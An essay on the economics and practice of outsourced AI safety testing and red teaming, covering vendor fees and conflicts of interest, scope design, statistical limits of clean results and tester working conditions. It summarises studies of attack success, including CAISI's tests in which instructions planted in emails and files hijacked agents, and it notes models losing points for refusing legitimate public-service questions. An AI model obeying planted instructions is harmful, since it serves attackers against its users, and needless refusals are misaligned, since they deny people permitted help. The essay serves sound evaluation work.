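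Whether an outcome-based fee works well depends on which outcome it rewards. Reuters described a cloud management deal in which the German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year, and then pays according to efficiency gains and other business results. That may be sensible for cloud management, but in safety testing a product manager would naturally think of rewarding a launch on schedule or no critical failures outstanding on launch day. Paying for either would reward the vendor for finding fewer problems.

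Such terms would also break a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories about outside evaluators who work inside leading AI companies. The condition is that evaluators should accept no payment contingent on their findings. Read literally, that rules out payment per finding too. The second-year fees in Gujarat suggest a better outcome to pay for. Auditors earned more when their readings matched an independent measurement, whether the readings were good or bad for the plant. A client could do this with an AI test only if it paid a second team to repeat part of the work.

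Most clients are probably safest paying an hourly fee, or a fixed price under a contract that requires a minimum number of hours from named people. Under either arrangement, the vendor's pay doesn't depend on what it finds.

Vendors seem to be moving toward contracts that pay for outcomes. The chief executive of TCS told Reuters that about 80 percent of the contracts in its finance, human resources and other business services segment now depend on outcome measures. Someone familiar with the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. At Cognizant, according to Malik, 45 percent of business process outsourcing (BPO) contracts are outcome-based. Infosys has seen no significant increase, and such deals are still a small part of the industry's revenue. But BPO firms supply some of the people who do red teaming, so a client that buys testing from one may well be offered these terms.

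### The price cuts of 2026

Clients have been demanding steep discounts from Indian IT firms because AI lets the firms do the same work with fewer people. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, told Reuters in August 2026 that its clients wanted the same work faster and for 25 to 30 percent less. In September, Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that some clients reopen contracts before they expire.

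The effect on the whole industry is smaller than these demands suggest. Webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Nomura that falling prices will reduce the firms' revenue by about 3 to 4 percent in the year to March 2027, and that the pressure could start to ease within two or three quarters. Clients across the industry do not all get what one client asks for on a single contract, and firms also win new work.

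None of these reports is about safety testing, so they do not show that anyone has cut a test short. But a discount gives vendors a reason to test less. A vendor that agrees to charge 25 percent less has to cut costs somewhere, and the client will notice if the payroll system stops working but not if testers try 200 attacks instead of 400. Vendors may be able to save some money without testing less, because software can do part of the work. The risk of shallow testing is greatest in the parts that still need people, such as checking answers in Bengali.

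Price pressure also makes vendors more anxious to keep the clients they have. Jimit Arora, who runs the research firm Everest Group, told Reuters that service providers face a "desperate" market. A vendor in that market would find it hard to tell a large client that its new assistant is unsafe. Some firms still refuse bad terms. Infosys told analysts in July that it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense, and the head of Tech Mahindra said his company would not match rivals' promises of productivity gains of 70 to 80 percent over five to seven years.

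### Vendors that earn from the model they test

A vendor may also depend on the company that built the model. On October 12, 2026, HCLTech and Anthropic announced a global partnership. HCLTech will set up an Anthropic business unit, build Claude into some of its software and develop Claude-based systems for clients, according to *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (The New Indian Express, 2026). HCLTech's chief executive, C Vijayakumar, said the partnership would support deployments in existing accounts and help win new ones.

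HCLTech also sells AI red teaming. Suppose an insurer buys a claims assistant based on Claude and hires HCLTech to test it. If the results are bad, the insurer may drop Claude, and HCLTech may lose the work of installing and running it, which could be worth far more than the test. This conflict is an inference from HCLTech's two lines of business. The New Indian Express does not report that HCLTech tests Claude, the companies disclosed no financial terms, and there is no public evidence that HCLTech has softened a finding about any model. HCLTech also has a reason to report problems, because it runs systems for banks and hospitals, and they will complain to it if an assistant it installed goes wrong.

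A client that wants a large vendor without such ties may struggle to find one. OpenAI's deployment partners include Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, Infosys and TCS, according to the brokerage report that IANS covered, and Infosys and TCS also partner with Anthropic. A firm that works with both labs has less reason to favor one lab's model, but it still earns more when the client installs a model than when the client waits. According to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026), a firm needs 1,000 certified practitioners to reach the top tier of the network. It recovers the cost of training them only if its clients use Claude.

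The conflict is easier to document at Accenture, a global consulting and IT services company. UKTN (2026) reported that in March 2026 the company completed its purchase of Faculty, a firm founded in 2014 that sells AI strategy, safety, design and implementation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would lead a program to red team and evaluate Anthropic's models, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Little can be concluded yet about how rigorous Faculty's testing will be, because these are still plans. The access is promising, though, because the evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with about as much access as an employee, while Apollo Research had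 three days with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The $2 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of those investments, not a fee. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluators. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, which is close to the lesson of Gujarat. It has gone ahead anyway, presumably because no pool exists yet.

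Accenture also makes money by installing Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, published on the same day as the evaluation deal, says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. A dedicated business group seems significant. This does not show that Accenture will go easy on Claude, but readers of its reports will have to rely more on trust than they would if the evaluator had no other business with Anthropic.

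Hiring a nonprofit avoids this conflict but may bring others. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's twelve member organizations are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff, including Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says that the Forum's conflict-of-interest rules miss pending job offers and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope is much the same as a vendor's hope for the next contract. The paper's illustration is an invented story about two siblings and their AI company, so it exposes gaps in the rules without showing that any real evaluation was biased.

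### Whether reputation keeps vendors honest

A vendor could reply that its reputation is worth more than any single contract. If HCLTech called a chatbot safe and it then leaked thousands of account balances, other banks would hear about it, and HCLTech would lose far more than it gained by pleasing one client. This risk probably does stop vendors from making up results outright.

The effect of a vendor's reputation depends on what the reputation is for and who holds it. Duflo and colleagues assume that an auditor picks the report that benefits it most, counting both the plant's payment and its concern for its reputation. In Gujarat, the regulator valued accuracy, but the plants hired and paid the auditors. Many of the auditors that the regulator considered the best told the researchers that they had scaled back or closed their auditing business and moved into consulting because they could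 not produce accurate reports at a profit.

More competition would not necessarily have helped. A client with many vendors can more easily find a lenient one, and Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical study of credit rating agencies in which greater competition made the information worse. They also suspect that the large, mostly nonprofit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants care more about their reputations and have less reason to distort their results. That is plausible, but the researchers had no data on how accurate those audits were.

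Reputation should work best at keeping vendors careful when the person choosing the vendor wants the truth and mistakes come to light quickly. A vendor has good reason to be careful if a bank's risk department hires it to test a chatbot for the department's own use, and customers could find a serious flaw two weeks after a clean report. Reputation works badly for rare or hidden harms. If an assistant gives slightly worse loan advice to customers with certain names, years may pass before anyone notices, and by then the vendor can say that the model has changed or that the contract never covered loans.

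Confidentiality weakens reputation further, because other banks cannot see the report and compare it with what happened later. They have to judge a vendor by its brand, its price and whether previous clients were pleased, and a client can be pleased with a test for reasons other than its quality. A large client can do better by recording the serious failures found after each vendor's test and consulting that record when it next hires.

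## Writing the scope of the test

After choosing a vendor, a client must agree with it on what to test. The statement of work specifies the harms, languages, types of user, attack methods and system version to be covered, the vendor's access, the time allowed and what counts as a failure. Any of these choices can exclude a serious problem from the test even if nobody is hiding it, as when the bank's vendor tests only the English chat window.

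No client or vendor seems to have published a statement of work for an AI safety test, so outsiders can't tell how narrow the scopes are. The evidence is better on how much a narrow scope can miss, because researchers have run AI tests with one feature changed and compared the results. Studies of ordinary software testing help explain why scopes are narrow.

### Harms, languages and users

Suppose the bank asks its vendor to check whether the chatbot reveals account details, insults customers or helps with fraud. The testers will write prompts about those three harms. They probably won't play a customer who is deep in debt and hints at suicide, so the report won't cover how the chatbot responds to such a customer.

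In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much such instructions affect test results. They rewrote the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to name different harms in more or less detail, then had an AI attacker follow each version against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Changing the harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). A report of few failures is therefore partly a result of what the client asked for. A human tester might stray from the instructions more often than the AI attacker did, but a BPO worker with a script is expected to follow it.

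Naming a harm more precisely can make a test less likely to expose failures. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but about 5 percent of the time when they named loss of life or making the poison ricin. The researchers think explicit requests trigger the model's refusals. A client that lists only the worst outcomes by name may therefore get a reassuring report about a system that fails when people approach the same subject indirectly.

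A standard list of harms can also miss local ones. In *Inspect India Evals*, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026) tested five models on general harms such as cybercrime and fraud, and all five refused every request. On questions about Indian public services such as Aadhaar and the UPI payments network, their scores ranged from 20 to 100 percent. Models lost points there for refusing legitimate questions as well as for helping with harmful ones, so the scores don't show how often a model helped with fraud. Each model got only five prompts per test. Still, a client that ordered only the general test would have seen no difference between the models.

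Safety results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and the responses to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same safety label only 12.8 percent of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because one odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement, a refusal and a safe answer count as different labels, and the AI model that assigned the labels made mistakes. But some of the differences matter. A prompt asking whether Brahmins are superior to other castes drew responses labeled "unsafe" in Hindi and "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi, so a vendor that tested only in Odia could have missed the problem.

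The type of user matters because the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used another AI model to rate the answers in 15,555 health conversations. The model rated about one in five conversations high-risk based on the conversation alone. The share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the model was also given what the user had revealed earlier, such as a chronic illness. Fitness advice went from being rated one of the safest categories to one of the riskiest. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because no clinician rated the answers. A blank test account is the easiest thing for a client to provide, but a vendor that begins every test as a new customer with no history can't find this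 kind of problem.

### Attacks, access and version

A statement of work may list the attack methods, often by citing a published collection. This makes the test repeatable, but the developer may already have trained the model to resist those attacks.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared standard attacks on AI agents with attacks tailored to a particular model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in the emails and files the agents read. The best attack in an existing public collection worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then built new attacks for that model, using some tasks to develop them and others to test them, and the best of these worked 81 percent of the time. A client that had ordered only the standard collection would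 have thought its agent far safer than it was. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, is now very old, and today's models may resist both sets of attacks better.

The terms of access can make a failure impossible to find. If the test copy of the bank's chatbot has no account records behind it, testers can't find out whether the chatbot would reveal a customer's balance. If the bank's security software locks an account after three suspicious messages, a tester with two accounts will soon run out of attempts and could miss a failure that a criminal with a thousand accounts might find. Clients often have good reasons for these limits, such as protecting their customers' privacy.

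The version tested can differ from the version launched. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the smaller "mini" versions of ChatGPT's models gave riskier health advice than the full-sized ones, although people using the mini versions may also have asked different questions. A bank that tests a full-sized model in March and switches to a mini one in June to save money is running a system nobody has tested. The model is only one part of the product. SecureBio says it tests versions as close as possible to the one the lab will release, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. The bank's test would also need to include the instructions it gives the model and the documents the chatbot can search.

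### Time and the definition of a failure

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, in which the time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. A short test favors attacks that fit in one message. In half an hour, a tester can send fifty blunt requests for a stranger's account balance or hold two or three long conversations that slowly win the chatbot's cooperation. The fifty requests look better in a report but are probably less like what a patient fraudster would do.

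The definition of a failure can exclude problems that the testers found. A client used to conventional software might count a failure only if the tester can reproduce it three times in a row, which is a sensible rule for a payroll bug. But if an attack gets the chatbot to reveal a balance in 30 of 100 attempts, three attempts in a row will all succeed less than 3 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), so the leak would almost never count as a failure.

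More attempts can also raise the measured success rate of an attack. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a bad answer with a 1 percent chance of appearing on each try has a 98 percent chance of appearing at least once in 392 tries. A vendor could therefore truthfully report either that an attack fails 99 percent of the time or that it almost always works eventually. The second statement is more relevant if attackers can keep trying for free.

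The test also needs a grader to decide which answers are bad, and the grader is often another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and an automated grader judges 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports failure rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. A bank choosing between two suppliers would see a difference that does not exist, and it could make the same mistake when comparing results from before and after a repair.

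### Why scopes end up narrow

The closest study of how vendors and clients divide up testing is about conventional software. Xia, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *An Industrial Experience Report on Test Outsourcing Practices*, interviewed ten managers and team leaders at Insigma Technology, then the second-largest IT outsourcing company in China, and surveyed 140 of its testers. The managers described three types of contract:

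- In a basic contract, which made up about 20 percent of the work, the client wrote the test cases and the vendor carried them out.
- In an intermediate contract, about 60 percent, the two companies' testers designed and ran the tests together.
- In an advanced contract, the remaining 20 percent, the client had no testers and the vendor designed everything.

The head of Insigma's testing department said the company gained the most from basic contracts and the least from advanced ones. A basic job needed only one or two senior testers to lead some juniors, while an advanced job took up several senior testers, who were expensive and scarce and could have been supervising other projects. Insigma still concentrated on intermediate contracts, because a company that did only basic work would lose its competitive edge.

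The same economics probably apply to AI testing. Running a fixed set of prompts takes fewer experts than inventing attacks on an unfamiliar system, so a vendor has a reason to propose a scope made up mostly of fixed prompts, especially under a fixed-price contract. The client may well accept, because a list of 1,500 prompts is easier to understand and approve than a promise that two experts will spend three weeks looking for flaws.

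One of Insigma's project managers said that clients mostly wanted fast testing that covered many aspects of a system, whereas companies testing their own software often wanted deep testing that would find more bugs. Clients of the advanced type often didn't know how to test the product or measure success, only that their users should be satisfied when the product was released.

The survey asked testers which challenges they had faced and let them choose more than one. Customer satisfaction got 104 votes, tight schedules 80 and unfamiliar domains 78. On basic contracts, satisfying the customer meant following the client's test cases and finishing on time, even though some of the cases were badly designed or contradicted the requirements. A tester on such a contract who notices a gap in the client's test cases has little to gain by pointing it out. Unfamiliar domains also caused problems. One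 team leader recalled that Insigma had failed on its first project for a US bank mainly because the team did not know enough about finance.

Insigma's testers also rarely saw the source code. Most clients could share only the finished program because of their security and privacy policies, so testers had to learn how it worked from documents. The department head said that complex business rules were often hard to describe in words and hard to design tests for without the code. An AI vendor has a similar problem if the bank won't show it the chatbot's instructions or the guardrail's rules. Reading these would help the testers decide where to start, but wouldn't reveal everything, because much of a model's behavior comes from its training.

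This is one company's experience as its staff described it, and the researchers did not measure how many bugs each type of contract missed. It shows that the pressures exist, and because the contracts are similar, the same pressures probably exist in AI testing.

Testing in-house doesn't remove these pressures. Martin, Rooksby and colleagues (2007), in *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, spent 30 days observing a company with seven full-time employees that made software for building mobile applications. Its final testing phase lasted for whatever time remained between finishing the program and releasing it. The team paid the most attention to features that large customers were likely to use in the next release. A programmer tested one new feature, which no customer had specifically requested, with free online services, finished as the testing period was ending, and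 used the result as a sales demonstration. The researchers don't blame the company, because its priority was survival and more thorough testing of a feature that nobody might use would have been a poor use of its time.

But the seven employees had an advantage over an outside vendor. When a test of their new message server went wrong, they dropped the planned test and looked for the cause, and one of them eventually found a mistake by reading the code. A vendor might have needed the client's permission for the extra hours, and at Insigma it probably wouldn't have had the code.

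### What 1,500 clean prompts would show

In one version of its red-teaming page, HCLTech says its team ran more than 1,500 adversarial prompts for a transportation company, found 14 percent more vulnerabilities than standard testing methods did, and saved $500,000 by preventing failures. The example is illustrative, so its figures are useful only for calculating how much a test might cover.

If a vendor runs 1,500 prompts and none produces a failure, the chatbot's failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,500 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^1500. That chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.2 percent, and smaller when *p* is higher. The client can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.2 percent. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts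 gives nearly the same limit.

That is a strong result for the system as a whole, but the client probably wants to know about each harm in each language. If the vendor spread its prompts evenly over 10 harms and 5 languages, it used only 30 for each combination.

| What the client wants to know about | Clean prompts | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 1,500 | 0.2% |
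| One language | 300 | 1.0% |
| One harm | 150 | 2.0% |
| One harm in one language | 30 | 9.5% |
| One harm in one language for one of three user types | 10 | 26% |

So the same clean report that limits the overall failure rate to 0.2 percent is consistent with the chatbot helping with fraud in Bengali nearly one time in ten. Even that limit is slightly too low, because the client is looking at 50 combinations at once. If the chatbot failed 9.5 percent of the time in every combination, two or three would still be likely to come back clean. To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent in each combination, the vendor would need 299 clean prompts for each, or almost 15,000 in total. The five clean prompts per model in the Indian ministry's general safety test are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

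All of these limits hold only for prompts like the ones the vendor sampled. The calculation assumes the vendor drew its prompts at random from the same pool as the prompts the chatbot will receive after launch, and nobody can do that for attacks that criminals have not invented yet. It also assumes the prompts are independent. If the vendor wrote 30 attacks and had software reword each one 50 times, it has 1,500 prompts but not much more information than 30 would give. Finally, the calculation assumes the grader caught every failure.

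Large numbers of users create a further problem, because a failure rate of 0.2 percent would still produce 2,000 failures in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such rare failures from a small test. The researchers estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and used the ten riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the cases involving misuse. The method can therefore provide some information about rare failures even when a test finds none, but it assumes that later prompts resemble the earlier ones.

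The "14 percent more vulnerabilities" is harder to interpret, because HCLTech doesn't say how many the standard methods found. It could mean 114 instead of 100, or eight instead of seven. In the second case, the whole advantage would be a single finding, which another tester might have merged with one of the other seven. HCLTech also doesn't explain what the standard methods were or whether they used as many prompts. In another version of the page, HCLTech leaves out all three figures and says only that its team found "significantly more vulnerabilities". A client that reads either version should ask how many vulnerabilities each approach found.

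### Clauses that leave room for unplanned attacks

A client can't list a harm that it has not thought of, but it can pay someone to look for one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, gives credit for open-ended red teaming by both a company's own staff and a third party, in order to identify new kinds of risk. It gave one company's policy zero on both counts. A bank has less to fear than a lab does, but it can use the same idea in its statement of work with clauses like these:

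- The vendor will spend at least a fifth of its testing hours on attacks of its own choosing, including harms, languages and user types that this document does not list.
- The vendor will report any harmful behavior that its staff notice, whether or not it falls within the listed tasks.
- The client will provide a working copy of the system with realistic fake records, the instructions given to the model and a log showing which guardrail blocked each attack. The report will list anything the vendor requested and did not get.
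- The report will name the model, settings, tools and guardrails tested. If the client changes any of them before launch, the vendor will repeat an agreed part of the test.
- For each attack, the report will give the number of attempts and the number of failures. One failure is enough for a finding.
- The report will include the testers' instructions and a table showing how many prompts they used for each harm in each language.

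The second clause costs almost nothing and is meant to prevent vendor silence. The first costs more and is easier to abuse, since a vendor could bill for a week of aimless testing. The client should ask for the transcripts of those hours and have someone who knows the system read a few. The testers also need limits, such as staying out of real customers' accounts and stopping if an attack begins to affect the live service.

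Setting aside a fifth of the time for open-ended testing is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how much is best. If that meant running 1,200 planned prompts instead of 1,500, each combination of harm and language would have 24 prompts instead of 30, and the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result would rise from 9.5 to about 12 percent. The planned test would be slightly less precise, but testers would have time to look for harms that nobody listed.

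## Staffing and supervising the testers

Even with a good scope and a fair price, a vendor still has to find testers and decide how to judge their work. The testers choose which attacks to try, when to give up on a conversation and whether to record an odd answer. Those choices depend partly on how much time they have and what their supervisor checks.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues knew of few, if any, studies of AI red teaming itself. Most of the evidence in this section comes from researchers' interviews with outsourced content moderators and from press and union accounts of contract workers who rate AI answers. It is good evidence of how performance targets change what workers report, but weaker evidence of how testers invent attacks.

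### Who the vendors hire

*Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) describes how Indian vendors moderate posts for American social media companies. It draws on 35 interviews from early 2019. Nine were with moderators, three with people doing related work at Indian and regional social media firms, and six with vendors' managers. Most of the rest were with trade unions and civil society groups. No international social media company took part, so the study lacks the clients' perspective.

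According to Ahmad, the client writes the policies, handles the training, and supplies the software or sets strict standards for it. The vendor handles pay, leave, disputes and most of the hiring. Their contract measures the work mainly by volume and time.

The skills required are mostly generic, and many recruits are "freshers" in their first job. They sign a nondisclosure agreement and learn little about the work in advance, but they like the idea of working for a famous brand and hope the job will lead to a career in IT. Ahmad, citing *Moderating in Obscurity* (Ahmad and Krzywdzinski, 2022), includes "system analyst" and "process executive" among the job titles that vendors give moderators. A client reading the résumés of a proposed testing team could therefore mistake moderation experience, such as deleting spam, for technical experience.

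Pay varies widely. Monsumi Murmu reviews at least 800 violent or abusive videos and images a day from her home in Jharkhand, India, for about 20,000 rupees a month, according to a Guardian report retold in The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*. In the United States, people who rate Google's AI answers for GlobalLogic, a services firm owned by Hitachi, earn $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Many have advanced degrees (HR Grapevine, 2025).

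None of this shows whom Infosys or HCLTech would assign to a red-teaming job. They may use security engineers employed on much better terms, and a client can find out only by asking for the testers' names and backgrounds.

### Longer chains

The vendor may not employ all the testers itself. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on its Google contract in 2025, according to The Nation (2025). Some came through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after the agencies took their cut. A client that pays a good hourly rate for skilled people therefore can't assume the money reaches them.

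Each extra employer between the tester and the client also makes it slower to get a question answered. An agency worker who is unsure whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure may have to ask a team leader, who asks the vendor, who asks the client. A worker with a daily target to meet may guess instead, because it is quicker.

Mark Graham, who directs the labor research unit Fairwork, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that these jobs are easy to move, and he expects the competition to drive down wages and protections. Moving the jobs can also mean losing experienced workers. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus International laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona who had moderated content for Meta, citing the end of that contract, and the next vendor will have to do without what they had learned. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller union is suing both companies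 and calls the layoffs retaliation against workers for exercising their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

### What targets do to decisions

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they reach decisions, and watched some work over screen-share. The moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to *Judgement call* (2025), a summary from Chatterjee's university, the University of Queensland. That allows about 19 seconds per item without breaks. The moderators also had to get at least 95 percent of their decisions right.

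*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' own article about the study, describes a moderator whose software required four steps to make a post less visible but only two to remove it. To keep up her pace, she skipped posts that needed four steps, such as impersonations, and they often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, the same difference led moderators to remove posts that they should only have made less visible.

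A quota pushes testers toward whichever decision is quickest, so it doesn't always make them too lenient. The design of the form determines which decision is quickest. If a tester can pass a chatbot's answer with one click but must supply a screenshot, a severity rating and a paragraph of explanation to fail it, doubtful answers will tend to pass.

Another moderator's supervisor had told her that no words the software highlighted in yellow should remain on a profile. The researchers watched her delete them without considering the context. They also found that moderators reduce long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts that covers the clearest violations. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, and the researchers did not measure how many decisions were wrong. But they saw moderators take shortcuts, which is stronger evidence than complaints about pressure.

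The study also casts doubt on the old idea that cultural differences explain poor moderation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2019), several people whom the researcher Sarah Roberts interviewed complained about the work of Indian moderators and blamed such differences. Cultural differences may contribute, but 19 seconds is too short for anyone to work out whether an insult is a joke between friends.

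Moderators in other countries describe similar targets. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes one who told Equidem, a labor rights group, that he had to review 700 to 1,000 cases per shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. At that pace, 1,000 cases would take at most three hours and 20 minutes, which is short for a shift, so he may have had other duties or been thinking of the easy cases.

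The Indian vendors in Ahmad's study first warned moderators who missed their targets, then moved them to simpler work and eventually fired them. Vendors may also score people on several measures. In an outline of their research on moderation, Maric and Schuessler list accuracy, average handling time and productive time, which excludes team meetings. A red teamer scored this way would lose productive time by attending a meeting where colleagues explain an attack that has just worked.

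### How a tester learns to ignore what the guidelines omit

Suppose a BPO firm tests a bank's chatbot. Each tester must complete 80 conversations a day, or one every six minutes, using a guideline that lists nine kinds of failure. A quality analyst rechecks 20 of the 80 and expects the tester to have followed the guideline in at least 19.

A tester plays a customer who has fallen behind on a loan, and the chatbot suggests that he stop buying insulin until he has caught up. None of the guideline's nine categories covers medical harm, so the tester spends 18 minutes, enough time for three conversations, writing a note to explain the problem. The analyst uses the same guideline, finds no category that fits, and marks the entry as an error. This lowers the tester's score and uses up the one error the tester is allowed, even though the finding was the most serious of the week.

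The next time something like this happens, the tester clicks "no violation", which takes a second and follows the guideline. When a recruit asks about odd answers, the tester tells them to do the same. The client sees high accuracy scores and no failures outside its nine categories, and concludes that the guideline is complete.

The example is invented, and nobody seems to have documented the whole sequence in an AI test. Its targets, penalties, shortcuts and shrinking guidelines come from findings in the moderation studies. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that moderators rely on shared knowledge to make decisions, so one person's shortcut could become a team's habit.

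The analyst in this example measures accuracy by comparing the tester's answer with the client's own rules, so a tester can score 100 percent while missing the worst problem in the system. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, a second team measured the pollution again, so an auditor scored well by being right. A clause that requires staff to report any harmful behavior they notice will not help much if they lose time and points whenever they follow it.

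### GlobalLogic and Covalen

GlobalLogic's raters are the best-documented contract workers in AI. The company had long supplied Google with "generalist raters" for its search engine and in 2023 added "super raters" for Google's AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. They edit, rewrite and test answers, which is closer to evaluation than red teaming.

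One rater said she felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, Futurism reports. Similar complaints had surfaced in 2023, when six Google contract workers told Bloomberg that they had to judge answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes, according to OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*. In three minutes, a person with no medical training can check whether an answer is polite and well organized, but probably not whether a dose it recommends is safe.

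In response to the more recent complaints, Google said that the raters' feedback helps it "measure how well our systems are working" and does not directly affect its algorithms or models. This answers the claim that underpaid raters make the AI seem smart, but it is less reassuring about safety, because if Google uses the ratings to measure its systems, hurried ratings produce poor measurements.

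The raters have also had little job security. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on a labor complaint that accused GlobalLogic of illegally silencing workers. A team leader said the company had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. That August, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs, and some allege that the layoffs were meant to silence protests. One contractor, Andrew Lauzon, said he asked for a reason and was told only that the project was ramping down. These disputes were about pay and conditions, not the raters' findings, but raters who have seen colleagues dismissed by email have good reason to avoid attracting attention.

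The clearest public case of contract workers doing something like red teaming comes from Covalen, an Irish outsourcing firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* retells a WIRED investigation of a project called Cannes, which was active as recently as April 21, 2026. Hundreds of contractors set up accounts as fictitious teenagers and sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI to see how the chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex. They recorded the replies in spreadsheets. The companies behind the three chatbots did not know about the project, which Meta calls routine safety work.

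Cannes shows that a client will give a large outsourced team the sensitive task of playing vulnerable users. It reveals little about whether testers soften their findings, because the contractors were testing Meta's competitors, and Meta had no obvious reason to want mild results.

About 2,000 Covalen workers had reported repeated cuts to benefits since January 2025 while productivity demands rose, according to CWU (2026), the Irish union that organizes them. In April 2026, while Cannes was still running, Covalen told staff that about 720 jobs were at risk, and workers held a one-day strike in May, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*. It is not clear how many of the testers who posed as suicidal teenagers were among those at risk of losing their jobs.

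### Whether red teaming is repeating moderation's history

Gillespie and colleagues argue that AI companies are treating red teaming much as social media companies treated moderation. The platforms first let their own employees decide, privately and largely by intuition, what counted as harmful. As the work grew, they moved much of it to contractors with fewer protections and little chance of a career. Many platforms were slow to deal with the psychological harm, and moderators sued. The researchers find that AI companies are starting down the same path. These companies draw up their lists of harms in private and increasingly send the work to outside vendors, often overseas. Their lists also look much like the platforms' lists (hate speech, self-harm, child abuse and so on).

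Later reporting supports the essay's point about labor. Covalen did both Meta's moderation and Cannes, and GlobalLogic went from rating search results to rating AI answers, so in both cases AI companies used the same vendors and the same sort of contract. The essay also points out that business customers want chatbots that behave predictably, so AI companies have a financial reason to make their products safe and to set up red teams quickly. Social media companies probably had a weaker incentive, so the outcome could be better this time, although the essay does not make that comparison.

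A larger difference is that red teamers have to invent attacks, which probably makes quotas more damaging than they are in moderation. A red teamer who has to make fifty attacks a day can most easily do it by rewording yesterday's fifty. This meets the quota, but the client learns almost nothing new. Nobody complains about an attack that no tester tried, whereas a person threatened in a post that a moderator missed may complain.

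Inventive testers are also harder to replace than people who apply a rule, so security specialists may be able to insist on better conditions. GlobalLogic's raters had no such protection, despite their advanced degrees.

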